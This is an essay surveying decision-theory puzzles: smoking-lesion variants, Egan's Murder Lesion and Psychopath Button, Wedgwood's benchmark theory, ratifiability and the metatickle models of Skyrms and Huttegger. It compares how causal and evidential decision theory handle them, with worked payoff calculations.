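| Good person takes the sword | +10 | −90 |
| Evil person takes the sword | 0 | −100 |
| Either leaves it | 0 | 0 |

Apart from one entry, these are Treutlein's payoffs. (The commenter thinks that Treutlein should also have put 0, not −100, for a robot that dislikes smoking and imagines being destroyed.)

Someone who believes that most of the kingdom is evil would be foolish to pick up the sword, even if she is good, because given what she knows, she will probably spend her life scratching. The commenter adds that she should take it if most people are good, but with these payoffs, more than 90 per cent of them would have to be good.

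According to the commenter, it might seem that a good person should take the sword because a real person would notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, and could conclude that she was good. The robots lack this and other routes to self-knowledge. If the people of this kingdom lack them too, the commenter finds it intuitively clear that they should not take the sword.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it obvious that the smoke-lover should smoke. It also makes CDT look better than the figures alone do, because a follower of CDT would recognise that her ignorance was making her worse off. A good person would value a free test of her type at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, since she would take the sword only if the test showed that she was good. She would therefore accept the test, whereas the evidential smoker with the unreliable signal turned down free information about her urge.

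But the commenter overlooks that people can still learn their type from what they choose. If good people choose the sword and evil people don't, everyone who chooses it is good and nobody gets the itch. It would be a reckless gamble for an outsider to hand the sword to a random citizen, who would get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 on average. (This is also the value of smoking in Treutlein's case if each type's utilities are weighted by that type's probability, so a robot that avoided the mismatch would abstain under either theory.) But a citizen who chooses the sword by following EDT isn't a random citizen, because evil people who do the same calculation decline it.

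The commenter's change to the payoffs slightly weakens this answer. An evil person who knows that nearly all wielders are good will assign a value of nearly 0 to taking the sword, so a small miscalculation could lead him to take it. Treutlein's other robots aren't tempted in this way, because they lose 100 by smoking in either column.

A causal theorist will say, correctly, that taking the sword can't make anyone good, and that until she chooses, a good person has no more reason than an evil one to expect to be safe. The dispute is over whether a person may evaluate an option using evidence that she will have only if she chooses it. Demski's smoke-lovers lost 10 because using such evidence kept them from smoking, whereas Treutlein's lose 10 because they refuse to use it.

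### The forgetful football fan

Partly because of Treutlein's comment, Demski almost entirely gave up on CDT. He later devised a more ordinary example, in which an absent-minded football fan always forgets which team is his favourite. The fan knows that he buys sports memorabilia on impulse and that he almost always buys his own team's. He loves having his team's things and would hate to own another's. He is in a shop looking at mugs for several teams and has to decide whether to buy one.

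Suppose there are five teams, the right mug is worth +10, a wrong one −10 and no mug 0. Suppose also that 95 per cent of his past purchases were right, whichever team was on the mug. EDT gives each mug the same value:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.

The favourite team is a hidden cause of his choice, so CDT cuts its link with the purchase. Each team then has a one in five chance of being his, and each mug is worth

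0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6.

Under CDT he leaves without a mug. Under EDT he buys one, though the calculation doesn't tell him which.

To explain how a fan who chooses by either formula could have a record of buying the right mug, Demski gives him a small bias. After the fan's decision procedure calculates the expected utilities, it adds a tiny amount to that of any purchase connected with his favourite team. Under EDT the five mugs are tied at 9, so the bias breaks the tie and he buys the right one, which makes his belief that he usually chooses well true. Under CDT the bias raises one mug from −6 to very slightly above −6, which is still worse than buying nothing.

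The bias can keep the habit going but couldn't have started it. If the fan had only ever bought mugs at random, one in five of those mugs would have been right, and EDT would also have valued each mug at −6. As with Treutlein's robots, EDT does well only if people like the agent have already been choosing well.

Demski credits Tom Everitt with the view that CDT doesn't use all the available information when it plans. The fan knows that his hand tends to go to the right mug, which is valuable information, but CDT has him ignore it. As Demski summarizes it, EDT wrongly treats evidence as influence, while CDT throws out the evidence along with the influence.

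CDT can use this information if the fan first commits himself to buying some mug and then picks one. When he picks, the mugs are tied at −6 under CDT, and the bias leads him to his own team's. He can foresee this when he decides whether to commit himself. Committing would *cause* him to end up with the right mug, so even under CDT it is worth about 10 and he should do it. The fan and the mugs are the same in Demski's version, but CDT goes wrong there because he has to choose among five particular mugs, without the option of buying whichever one his bias leads him to.

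That weakens the example as an objection to CDT, since most shoppers can decide to buy something and then see what they reach for. The defence is much weaker for Treutlein's robots, whose only options are to smoke or to abstain.

### Egan's two cases

Causal decision theory recommended too much caution in the last three examples. Philosophers had already been debating cases in which it seems to recommend too little. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007), Egan accepts that the smoking lesion refutes EDT and then uses similar lesion cases to argue against CDT.

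In the first case, the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 because he will find out, and not shooting is worth 0. She has practised, her gun is accurate and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she were to shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

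According to CDT, Mary should fire, because she currently thinks a shot would probably hit. But if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would conclude that she probably had the lesion and would miss. Egan thinks shooting would be irrational. His general principle is that, given two options, people shouldn't choose the one they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

His second case is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan gives no numbers for this case, so suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, dying is worth −100 and doing nothing is worth 0. If he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 under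 CDT, so he should press. If 95 per cent of people who press are psychopaths, pressing is worth 0.5 − 95 = −94.5 under EDT, so he should not press.

Egan admits that some people don't share his intuition about Mary, but he reports that almost everyone shares his intuition about Paul, and he needs only one successful counterexample. He doesn't argue for a return to EDT, and he says he has no other theory to offer.

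### Defending CDT by letting the agent keep thinking

The main defence is that Egan stops Mary's deliberation too early. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe James Joyce's 2012 version of this defence, which builds on earlier work by Skyrms. An agent should act on all the information freely available to her, including how her options currently look to her. If shooting looks attractive, Mary should become more confident that she will shoot. She should then think it more likely that she has the lesion, which makes shooting look less attractive. She should keep adjusting until her opinions settle.

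Joyce's version of the case has figures that show where they settle. One person in five has the lesion. Eight in ten of those shoot and always miss, whereas only one in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30 and a hit 10. At the start, shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2,

which is better than nothing. But of every 1,000 people, 160 with the lesion shoot and 80 without it, so two shooters in three have it. As Mary becomes more confident that she will shoot, her probability of having the lesion rises from 0.2 towards two-thirds. At 0.25 shooting is worth exactly 0, the same as not shooting, and she has no reason to change her mind any further.

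Philosophers disagree about what she should then do. Joyce holds that she may choose either option, and Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT determines only what she should believe. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also treats the Murder Lesion as an unstable decision, and argues that what it calls the Simple Response is enough to show that such cases are not counterexamples to CDT.

Soares and Levinstein object that Mary would still shoot some of the time. They assume that she picks at random, with chances that match her final opinions about what she will do, and they put her chance of shooting at 25 per cent however strong the correlation is. That figure isn't quite right, because 25 per cent is her probability of having the lesion, which equals her chance of shooting only if everyone with the lesion shoots and nobody else does. With Joyce's rates, her probability of having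 the lesion reaches 25 per cent when she is about 32 per cent confident of shooting.

The correction doesn't remove the objection. If the correlation is nearly perfect, people who follow this procedure shoot a quarter of the time, almost always miss, and average about −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0. Paul does better under the same procedure. If 1 per cent of people who leave the button alone are psychopaths, he settles at about a 9 per cent chance of pressing. So Soares and Levinstein think that CDT comes close to the right answer about the button but doesn't quite reach it.

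The defence also requires Mary to observe how attractive her options look to her, which the smoking robots cannot do.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument already exists against CDT, so if Newcomb's problem and its relatives don't refute the theory, neither do these. That is a notable concession from a defender of EDT, but the two kinds of case differ. Someone who has decided to take both of Newcomb's boxes still thinks that doing so will leave her $1,000 better off, whereas Mary, once she has decided to shoot, thinks that shooting will make things worse. A causal theorist can be comfortable with the first decision and still feel that something has gone wrong with the second.

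Some philosophers have responded to such cases by revising CDT. Neuteboom's *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014) adds a requirement to it, and *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* proposes a revised theory in which agents still ignore news about how good things were before they acted.

### Is the Murder Lesion itself ill-posed?

Demski cites *Cheating Death in Damascus* for the view that the Murder Lesion is ill-posed in the same way as the smoking lesion, but Soares and Levinstein make a narrower complaint. They call the case underspecified for functional decision theory (FDT), the theory they defend. FDT's recommendation is the output of a fixed calculation, which a lesion can't change any more than it can change the sum of two numbers. If the lesion affects whether people shoot, it must do so at some other point, and the case doesn't specify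 where. They think a causal theorist can avoid the problem, because she may believe that she intervenes directly on her act and accept an arrow from lesion to shooting as a complete account of the lesion's effect.

This exemption seems too generous. Suppose everyone in Joyce's population has the same payoffs and follows CDT without revising their opinions along the way, and the lesion affects only their aim. They all value shooting at 2, so they all shoot. One shooter in five then has the lesion, the same rate as in the whole population, so shooting is no evidence of it. Their average payoff is 2, and EDT would also advise them to shoot. The rates of eight in ten and one in ten can't hold in this population, for the same reason that the smoking correlation couldn't hold among EDT agents with the same tastes.

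Joyce's story does contain an explanation of the rates. The lesion fortifies people's nerve, and most people without it can't bring themselves to pull the trigger. Suppose, then, that everyone decides to shoot but only those with enough nerve go through with it. Of 1,000 people, 160 shoot and miss and 80 shoot and hit, for a total of

160 × (−30) + 80 × 10 = −4,000,

or −4 each. The correlation is now perfectly stable. But deciding to shoot also *causes* an expected loss of 4, since it gets results mainly from people whose hands will shake. If CDT compares decisions, it tells Mary not to shoot, as Egan wanted.

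So Egan's case is not a counterexample on either reading. He needs a lesion that influences Mary's deliberation without her noticing, as a robot's utility function influences its choice.

Soares and Levinstein fill in the details in a third way. Some people are hard-wired to shoot or to abstain, and the lesion makes people more likely to be wired to shoot. Everyone else does what FDT recommends. Suppose that 90 per cent of people act automatically and that, of these, nine in ten with the lesion shoot, as do one in ten without it. If FDT recommends shooting, 334 people in 1,000 shoot, and they average about −12. But 234 of them shoot automatically. Of the 100 who deliberate, 20 have the lesion and 80 don't, so they average +2. FDT therefore recommends shooting. Soares and Levinstein accept this result because, they say, the bad average comes from people whom no decision theory could have influenced.

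A follower of CDT or EDT who knew that she was one of the deliberators would make the same calculation and also shoot. On this reading, Egan's verdict is wrong and Mary should fire.

The Psychopath Button can be treated the same way. Soares and Levinstein prefer to think of psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways. Pressing the button is then part of what makes Paul a psychopath, and under FDT he never presses. But they note that one could also model psychopathy like the hard-wiring in the Murder Lesion, as a condition that partly controls what he does. Under that model, if Paul knew that he was deliberating freely and that psychopaths were as rare among free deliberators as in the population, pressing would again be worth 4.5 to him.

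People may be confident that Paul shouldn't press the button partly because they have in mind the more familiar idea of a psychopath, someone who feels little at the thought of killing. On that idea, Paul has a good deal of evidence about whether he is a psychopath before he decides. If he notices that the thought of all those deaths horrifies him, pressing would give him much weaker evidence that he is a psychopath than it would give a stranger watching him.

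## Decision rules that try to handle both kinds of case

In Demski's version of the problem, smoke-lovers do badly under EDT because they take into account what smoking would reveal about them. In Treutlein's version, which mirrors Demski's, they do badly under CDT because they ignore that information. A rule that handled both cases would let an agent learn about itself from its choice without treating the choice as a way to change what it learns.

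### Gain

Replying to Treutlein under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski suggested comparing two acts by what he called their gain. For an act a and its alternative b,

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(b)).

The first term is the value that EDT gives to a. To get the second, the agent updates on doing a, then works out what would happen if something set the act to b instead. Since do(b) doesn't change the causes of the choice, what the agent learned about them from a still holds. The agent picks the act with the larger gain.

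In Demski's original case, a smoke-lover that smokes learns that it is probably on the hunter's list. It would still probably be on the list if something then made it abstain, so the bad news appears in both terms and cancels out. Smoking is 10 better for a smoke-lover in both columns of the payoff table. Its gain is therefore 10 and the gain of abstaining is −10, whatever the probabilities, and the smoke-lovers smoke. For the other robots the gains are −1 and 1, so they abstain. (Demski worried that his own argument was circular, because he had assumed that smoking would be good evidence of being a smoke-lover. With these payoffs he didn't need the assumption.)

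In the mirrored case, the better act differs from one column to the other. A smoke-lover that smokes gets 10 if the hunter destroys it and −90 if he doesn't, while abstaining is worth 0 either way. Let s be P(smoke-lover | smoke) and t be P(smoke-lover | abstain). Then

Gain(smoke) = 10s − 90(1 − s) − 0 = 100s − 90

Gain(abstain) = 0 − [10t − 90(1 − t)] = 90 − 100t.

If only smoke-lovers choose to smoke, s is 1 and smoking has a gain of 10. Demski thought that abstaining would have a gain of 0, but Treutlein pointed out that it is usually much higher. A robot that abstains may well not be a smoke-lover, in which case smoking would have made it sick, so avoiding the sickness counts towards the gain of abstaining. Abstaining has the larger gain whenever t is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, t is 0.5 if no smoke-lover smokes and falls towards 0 as more of them do, so the gain of abstaining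 is between 40 and 90. The smoke-lovers therefore abstain, as they do under CDT, and Demski conceded the point.

The rule can even do worse than CDT. Suppose 950 of 1,000 robots are smoke-lovers. Under CDT, smoking is worth 100 × 0.95 − 90 = 5 to them, so they all smoke. Under the gain rule they can't all smoke, because then hardly any abstainers would be smoke-lovers and abstaining would have a gain of about 90. The rates settle where t is 0.8, with 750 smoke-lovers smoking and the other 200 abstaining along with the 50 robots that hate smoking.

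The football fan does better. Gain is defined only for a choice between two acts, so suppose he compares buying one particular mug with leaving the shop. If he buys the mug, he learns that it is 95 per cent likely to be his team's, which gives buying a gain of 9. If he learns nothing about his team by leaving, the mug he left behind would have been worth −6 to him, so leaving has a gain of only 6 and he buys the mug.

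### Benchmark theory

Treutlein noticed that gain resembles a theory by the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, the paper that sets out the theory, takes its title from a conversation in Tolkien. Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf answers that people can decide only what to do with the times they have. Wedgwood turns this into a principle of choice. An agent can't affect which state of the world she is in, so whether one state is better than another shouldn't matter to her decision. She needs to know only how her options compare within each state.

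His benchmark theory therefore measures each option against the average of all the options in the same state. If K is a state outside the agent's control and b(K) is that average, or benchmark, the value of an act is

V(a) = Σ P(K | a) × [U(a, K) − b(K)].

The weights are the ones EDT uses. With only two acts, each differs from the average by half the difference between them, so the value of each act is half its gain.

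Wedgwood wanted to agree with causal theorists about Newcomb's problem and with Egan about the Psychopath Button. His rule compares an option's payoff in each state with the average payoff of the options in that state, then weights the differences by how probable each state is if that option is chosen. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better in either state, so it scores $500 and taking one box scores −$500. For the button, suppose that pressing would prove that Paul is a psychopath and not pressing would prove that he isn't. If a world without psychopaths is worth 10, dying is worth −100 and leaving things as they are is worth 0, then pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5, so Paul should not press.

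The mirrored case has almost the same payoffs as the button case, but the evidence points the other way, since smoking is a sign of the state in which smoking is better. Halving the gains gives 5 for smoking and at least 20 for abstaining, so benchmark theory gets this case wrong too. Abstaining looks so good because of the sickness, which no smoke-lover would live to suffer.

*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes a similar fault in the button case. If a world without psychopaths is worth 100 to Paul rather than 10, and dying is worth −90, then pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −50, so by this rule he should press. Yet he is certain that if he presses he will die with the other psychopaths, and it is hard to see why a larger reward that he won't be alive to enjoy should change his mind.

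Benchmark theory has one advantage over gain in that it applies to any number of options. The fan has six, since he can buy any one of the five mugs or leave. Whichever team is his, one mug is worth 10, four are worth −10 and leaving is worth 0, so the benchmark is always −5. Relative to that benchmark, each mug is worth 9 + 5 = 14 and leaving is worth 5. He buys a mug, as he would under EDT.

In other cases the average causes trouble because an option nobody would want can change it. Wedgwood suggests excluding from the average any option that the agent is virtually certain not to choose, and any that another option dominates. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives an example that casts doubt on the second exclusion. An agent may press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that her twin in another room will do whatever she does. Her payoffs are as follows.

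| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The benchmarks for the three columns are $40, $30 and $100. If the twins act alike, red is $35 below its benchmark, green is $30 below and choosing neither is $40 below. Benchmark theory therefore recommends green, which will pay nothing, over choosing neither, which is certain to pay $60. Removing dominated options in advance would rule out green, but this is an extra rule, needed because the theory's own formula can rank a dominated option first.

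Ahmed raised a more general objection in *Push the Button* (2012). He argues that if the usual intuition about Egan's kind of case is right, preferences must violate transitivity in some other case. (Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) He thinks such a violation is untenable and concludes that CDT survives. Treutlein suspected that gain would violate transitivity, and Wedgwood himself gives an example in which benchmark theory does.

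| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

Choosing A or B is evidence that state 2 is 90 per cent likely, and choosing C is evidence that state 1 is 90 per cent likely. If only A and B are available, A is worth $305 and B is worth −$305. If only B and C are available, B is worth −$710 and C is worth −$810. If only A and C are available, C is worth $45 and A is worth −$405. So under the theory, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

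Wedgwood replies that these are three different situations, and that an agent is only ever in one of them and needs a ranking only for that one. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the theory also gives odd results when all three boxes are on offer. By the plain averages, A comes out best, although C never pays less than A and pays twice as much in state 2. If A is removed because C dominates it, the theory recommends B, even though A ranks above B when those are the only two options.

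### Ratifiable acts

Gain and benchmark theory both require an agent to compare a figure that assumes she does one thing with a figure that assumes she does another. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey had already proposed a condition that avoids this comparison. Newcomb's problem had convinced him that his evidential rule sometimes favoured the wrong act. His remedy was to choose for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). He called an act ratifiable if it passes this test.

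Jeffrey left the idea informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives the definition that later writers use. An act a is ratifiable if, for every available act b,

Σ P(K | a) × U(a, K) ≥ Σ P(K | a) × U(b, K).

The agent supposes that she has chosen a, updates on that, and checks whether any other act would now be better by the causal calculation. Both sides of this comparison use the same weights. When there are only two acts, the test requires the gain of a to be at least zero.

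| Case | Gain of each act | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes $1,000, one box −$1,000 | Both boxes |
| Smoke-lover, original payoffs | Smoke 10, abstain −10 | Smoke |
| Smoke-lover, mirrored payoffs | Smoke 10, abstain 40 to 90 | Smoke and abstain |
| Psychopath Button | Press −100, don't press −10 | Neither |

Jeffrey had hoped to do without causal notions, but Skyrms doubts that ratifiability lets him do so. To apply the definition, one must first separate the acts from the states they don't influence, which takes causal judgement, and someone who has done that could simply use CDT.

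After Treutlein had refuted gain, Demski reached the same condition by way of game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device privately tells each player what to do, and no player could do better by disobeying. Demski wanted an agent to be equally willing to go through with its own choice after hearing what the choice was. So he required the chosen act a* to be the act a that maximises

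E(U | a*, do(a)).

He called this causal-evidential decision theory, and later recognised it as ratifiability. (He also relaxed it slightly, so that a* need only be tied for best.)

The robots can use this rule without introspection because the epistemic module already contains the necessary conditional probabilities. In the original case, a smoke-lover would smoke whether it heard that it was going to smoke or abstain, so smoking is its only stable choice. In the mirrored case, if it hears that it will smoke, it concludes that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter is coming either way, so it smokes. If it hears that it will abstain, it could be of either type, and it abstains because it expects −40 from smoking. Both acts are therefore stable, provided that at least 90 per cent of smokers are smoke-lovers.

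Every mug is stable for the fan. If he supposes he is taking a particular mug, that mug is worth 9 to him and switching to another would be worth −9.75. Leaving is also stable, because it gives him no evidence about his team and he still values every mug at −6.

In all three cases, the best act for the agent is one of the stable ones. Because of this result, Demski partly returned to CDT. He thought CDT could get these examples right if the agent knew its own act before deciding, had the right causal beliefs, and happened to be at the right stable act.

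### When no act is ratifiable

Wedgwood rejects ratifiability because of the Psychopath Button. If Paul supposes he won't press the button, he is sure he isn't a psychopath and would rather press it. If he supposes he will press it, he would rather not. Neither act is ratifiable, but Wedgwood thinks not pressing is plainly the rational choice.

Skyrms has a similar example in which the right answer is less clear. A mean demon predicts what an agent will do and penalises her if the prediction is correct. She loses 50 if she chooses act 1 and the demon predicted it, 100 if she chooses act 2 and the demon predicted it, and nothing otherwise. Whichever act she settles on, she would then prefer the other.

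A familiar remedy from game theory is to let her randomise. Suppose she does act 1 with probability 2/3, and the demon predicts act 1 with the same probability, independently of how her coin lands. Then act 1 has an expected loss of 50 × 2/3 and act 2 of 100 × 1/3. Both are about 33, so she has no reason to change the odds. Halpern reports that Harper (1986) pointed out, in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, that ratifiable acts don't always exist unless agents can randomise.

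Halpern proves that randomising is enough under two assumptions. It must cost nothing, and it must carry no evidence of its own. The second assumption means that, if an agent does a with probability α and b otherwise, her probability for each state should be

P(K | mixture) = α × P(K | a) + (1 − α) × P(K | b).

His proof closely follows the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

Either assumption can fail. Halpern imagines a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he thinks the agent won't choose. Tossing a fair coin is then her only ratifiable choice. But suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees a coin toss. If she assumes she will toss the coin, she would rather take the red box outright, and if she assumes she will take the red box, she would rather take the blue one, so no choice is ratifiable. A small charge for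 tossing the coin in the original case has the same effect, because a fair toss does no better than taking either box even when it's free.

The mean demon, too, might foresee how the coin will land. The agent who randomises would then lose 50 two-thirds of the time and 100 otherwise. Her average loss would be about 67, whereas act 1 would have lost her only 50. She would still have nothing to regret by her own calculation.

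Harper treats cases with no ratifiable act as pathological and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation in them. Halpern thinks it quite ordinary for randomising to carry a penalty, since it takes mental effort. Skyrms thinks an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well take the act with the highest current expected utility, even if she expects to regret it.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce disagrees in his 2012 paper on regret and instability, and Halpern sides with him. They hold that the agent should take the act that CDT ranks best and put up with the regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively prefers Joyce's account. He credits Arntzenius and Wallace with the proposal to end deliberation in a mixed decision, and argues that in many of Egan's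 cases this proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly.

Demski extended his rule to mixed choices in a third post on the steelman. He saw that this might seem to defeat the purpose, because an agent that knows only its chances of taking each act no longer uses the information its actual act would give it. His answer draws on Joyce's distinction between what CDT requires people to believe and what it requires them to do. On this view, deciding means reaching stable beliefs about what one will do. The act comes afterwards and may be any act those beliefs allow.

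### When several acts are ratifiable

Randomising does not help an agent who has too many stable choices. Skyrms also describes a nice demon, who rewards an agent for doing what the demon predicted. The reward is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, and both acts are ratifiable. If the agent can also randomise, doing act 1 with probability 2/3 is a third stable choice, but its expected payoff of 0.67 is lower than that of either act.

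An obvious way to choose is to take the stable act with the highest expected utility, conditional on doing it. The nice demon's agent then gets 2, the fan buys a mug and the smoke-lovers in the mirrored case smoke. Demski found an example in which this goes wrong. Suppose that smoke-lovers in the mirrored case also hate being smoke-lovers, at a cost of 1,000. The cost is the same whether or not they smoke, so both acts are still stable. But their expected utilities are now

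Smoke: 10 − 1,000 = −990

Abstain: 0.5 × (−1,000) = −500,

if abstaining leaves a robot 50 per cent likely to be a smoke-lover. The robot chooses to abstain because abstaining lets it go on hoping that it isn't a smoke-lover. It is one anyway, and it has given up 10. This is the mistake that EDT makes in the original case, and a much milder self-hatred, anything above 20, would be enough to produce it. Ratifiability prevented the mistake there only because abstaining wasn't stable.

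Demski also considered a rule that chooses the stable act with the largest gain. In the mirrored case, that act is abstaining, so the failure Treutlein found returns.

Demski thought the self-hating robot's error was to choose between stable acts as if the choice could alter what it is, which suggests using CDT to make the selection. But CDT needs probabilities, and it isn't clear which ones to use. With the robot's initial 0.5, smoking comes out 40 worse than abstaining, so it abstains and still misses the 10. If it first updates on the act it is going to select, each stable act comes out best when the robot assumes it will select that act. He concluded that choosing among stable acts is the same problem as the original one of choosing an act.

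Letting the agent deliberate until her opinions settle might select an act, but where she ends up depends on where she starts. With the nice demon, someone who starts 90 per cent sure that she will do act 1 values it at 0.9 and act 2 at 0.2, so she becomes surer of act 1 and gets 1. The same happens to anyone who starts more than two-thirds sure of act 1.

The fan can't rank his five mugs, because every figure he can calculate is the same for all of them. Demski has to assume that whatever picks among them picks the right one. If the fan took the nearest mug, he would be just as confident that it was his team's, and he would be wrong four times out of five.

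## When self-knowledge makes the two theories agree

A smoker may notice which way she is leaning even if she can't observe what is pushing her towards a cigarette. If she has nearly decided to smoke, she will learn little more about the lesion by smoking. Several writers have tried to show that this kind of self-knowledge can make EDT and CDT agree, even if the agent can't observe all the causes of her choice.

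### From metatickles to a model of deliberation

The idea goes back to Eells's tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts its main step into symbols. Let T be the metatickle. If the lesion affects the choice only through the beliefs and desires that T describes, then

P(smoke | T, lesion) = P(smoke | T, no lesion).

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so

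P(lesion | T, smoke) = P(lesion | T, abstain),

and smoking is no longer news to someone who knows T.

Huttegger finds a gap in this argument. An agent's beliefs change while she deliberates, and Skyrms had pointed out that they change in a loop. Her leaning is evidence about the lesion, this evidence affects how good each act looks, and how good the acts look affects her leaning. Eells didn't make clear which stage of this process supplies the metatickle. Jeffrey chose the end of deliberation, but he didn't show that the correlation would have disappeared by then.

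Skyrms modeled the smoker's deliberation using s, her current probability that she will end up smoking. In the model, s rises while smoking has the higher expected utility, falls while abstaining does, and stays constant when the two are equal. If P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | abstain) never changed, a follower of EDT would grow more and more certain that she would abstain. To represent the metatickle, Skyrms assumed that the gap between these two probabilities shrinks continuously to zero as s approaches 0 or 1, since someone who is almost certain what she will do learns little from doing it.

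With the payoffs of the worked example, EDT favours smoking only while this gap is below 0.125. One of many formulas that fit Skyrms's assumption is 2.4s(1 − s), which gives the original gap of 0.6 when she is undecided. It equals 0.125 when s is about 5.5 or 94.5 per cent.

Someone who starts at 50 per cent therefore leans further towards abstaining until s settles at 5.5 per cent. If s fell any lower, the correlation would be too weak to outweigh the pleasure of smoking, and s would rise again. Only someone who starts above 94.5 per cent becomes certain that she will smoke. Skyrms described the same outcome in Newcomb's problem, where an agent is almost sure that she should take one box but is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

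This was a serious objection to Eells and Jeffrey because it holds even if nearly all their assumptions are true. Deliberation can still end in a state where EDT permits either act but CDT permits only one.

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, replied by giving up the law of motion and adding a sense of urgency, which makes the agent avoid indecision as the time to act approaches. Huttegger objects that a person's tendency to rush or to dither isn't part of her preferences, so the result is a new theory rather than EDT. *Metatickles and ratificationism* (1986), which also criticizes Eells's paper, grants that the deliberation Eells describes would remove the misleading evidence but argues that it would not always settle on the right act.

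### Huttegger's answer

Huttegger keeps the law of motion but changes the assumption about the correlation. Skyrms had assumed that the correlation disappears as the agent becomes certain what she will do. But in the state where Skyrms's smoker gets stuck, the gap is still 0.125, so she could still learn more from her metatickle. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop thinking just because the two acts look equally good for the moment.

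In his model, the agent's probability of each act follows Skyrms's law. At the same time, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other, whichever way she is leaning, and stay equal once they meet. He calls this movement the independence dynamics. He works the model out for Newcomb's problem and shows that, from almost any starting point, a follower of EDT becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

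The two theories can agree before the correlation reaches zero, but the agent may first lean towards the opposite choice. Suppose each round of thought removes a tenth of the smoker's remaining correlation. It starts at 0.6 and drops below 0.125 in the fifteenth round. Until then she leans more and more towards abstaining. After that, smoking looks better and she starts to lean towards it. In Newcomb's problem the change would take longer, because the extra thousand dollars is only a thousandth of the million. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the correlation starts at 0.8 and has to fall below 0.001, which takes 64 rounds.

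The result doesn't depend on the exact speed of either process. But it assumes that the correlation fades, and Huttegger says this assumption can fail. An agent may repeat the same thoughts without gaining information. A predictor may also know more about how the agent decides than she could discover by thinking.

Huttegger therefore limits his claim to agents who act with what he calls integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. If an agent expects her act to remain evidence after she has finished deliberating, she must believe that something else is influencing her. He thinks such a person doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent, and that a follower of CDT in her position should be just as uneasy.

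The smoking robots only partly fit Huttegger's model. Their choices depend only on their beliefs, utilities and decision rule, so they have integrity by his definition, but they lack the access to their own utilities that his model assumes. He defends that assumption by arguing that a decision theory can guide an agent only if she has access to the numbers it uses. Only one of the robots' two modules has this access.

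Lewis complains that partly rational people need advice too. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. CDT is also demanding for limited agents, who would have to work out all the relevant causal relationships. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't settle what Lewis's partly rational smoker should do.

### A problem where the path matters

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a case in which each act looks worse as soon as one leans towards it. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow, either in Damascus, where she is, or in Aleppo. He is a reliable predictor of where she will be, and she dies if she is in the same city as he is. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Then

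EU(stay) = 10x

EU(flee) = 9 − 10y.

Suppose deliberation has removed the correlation, so that the probabilities x and y are equal. Tereza now prefers to stay if their common value is above 0.45 and to flee if it is below. Her decision depends on that value, which the independence dynamics doesn't determine. In Newcomb's problem the common value makes no difference, because taking both boxes is always $1,000 better.

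Khan proves a general result of this kind for problems with two acts and two states, and concludes that the metatickle approach needs further work. A follower of CDT who thinks Death is 99 per cent reliable ends deliberation with about a 45 per cent chance of fleeing. Khan gives 47.4 per cent, but the stated payoffs yield the lower figure. Under EDT, Tereza may instead become certain that she will stay. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) had already argued that even ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems where neither act dominates.

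### Knowing one's own choice probabilities

Demski reached a more general agreement between the two theories by leaving out deliberation. *CDT=EDT?*, which introduces his posts on the subject, explains that in mid-2017 he began to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality. He came to believe that EDT and CDT are the same theory in the cases that should matter most.

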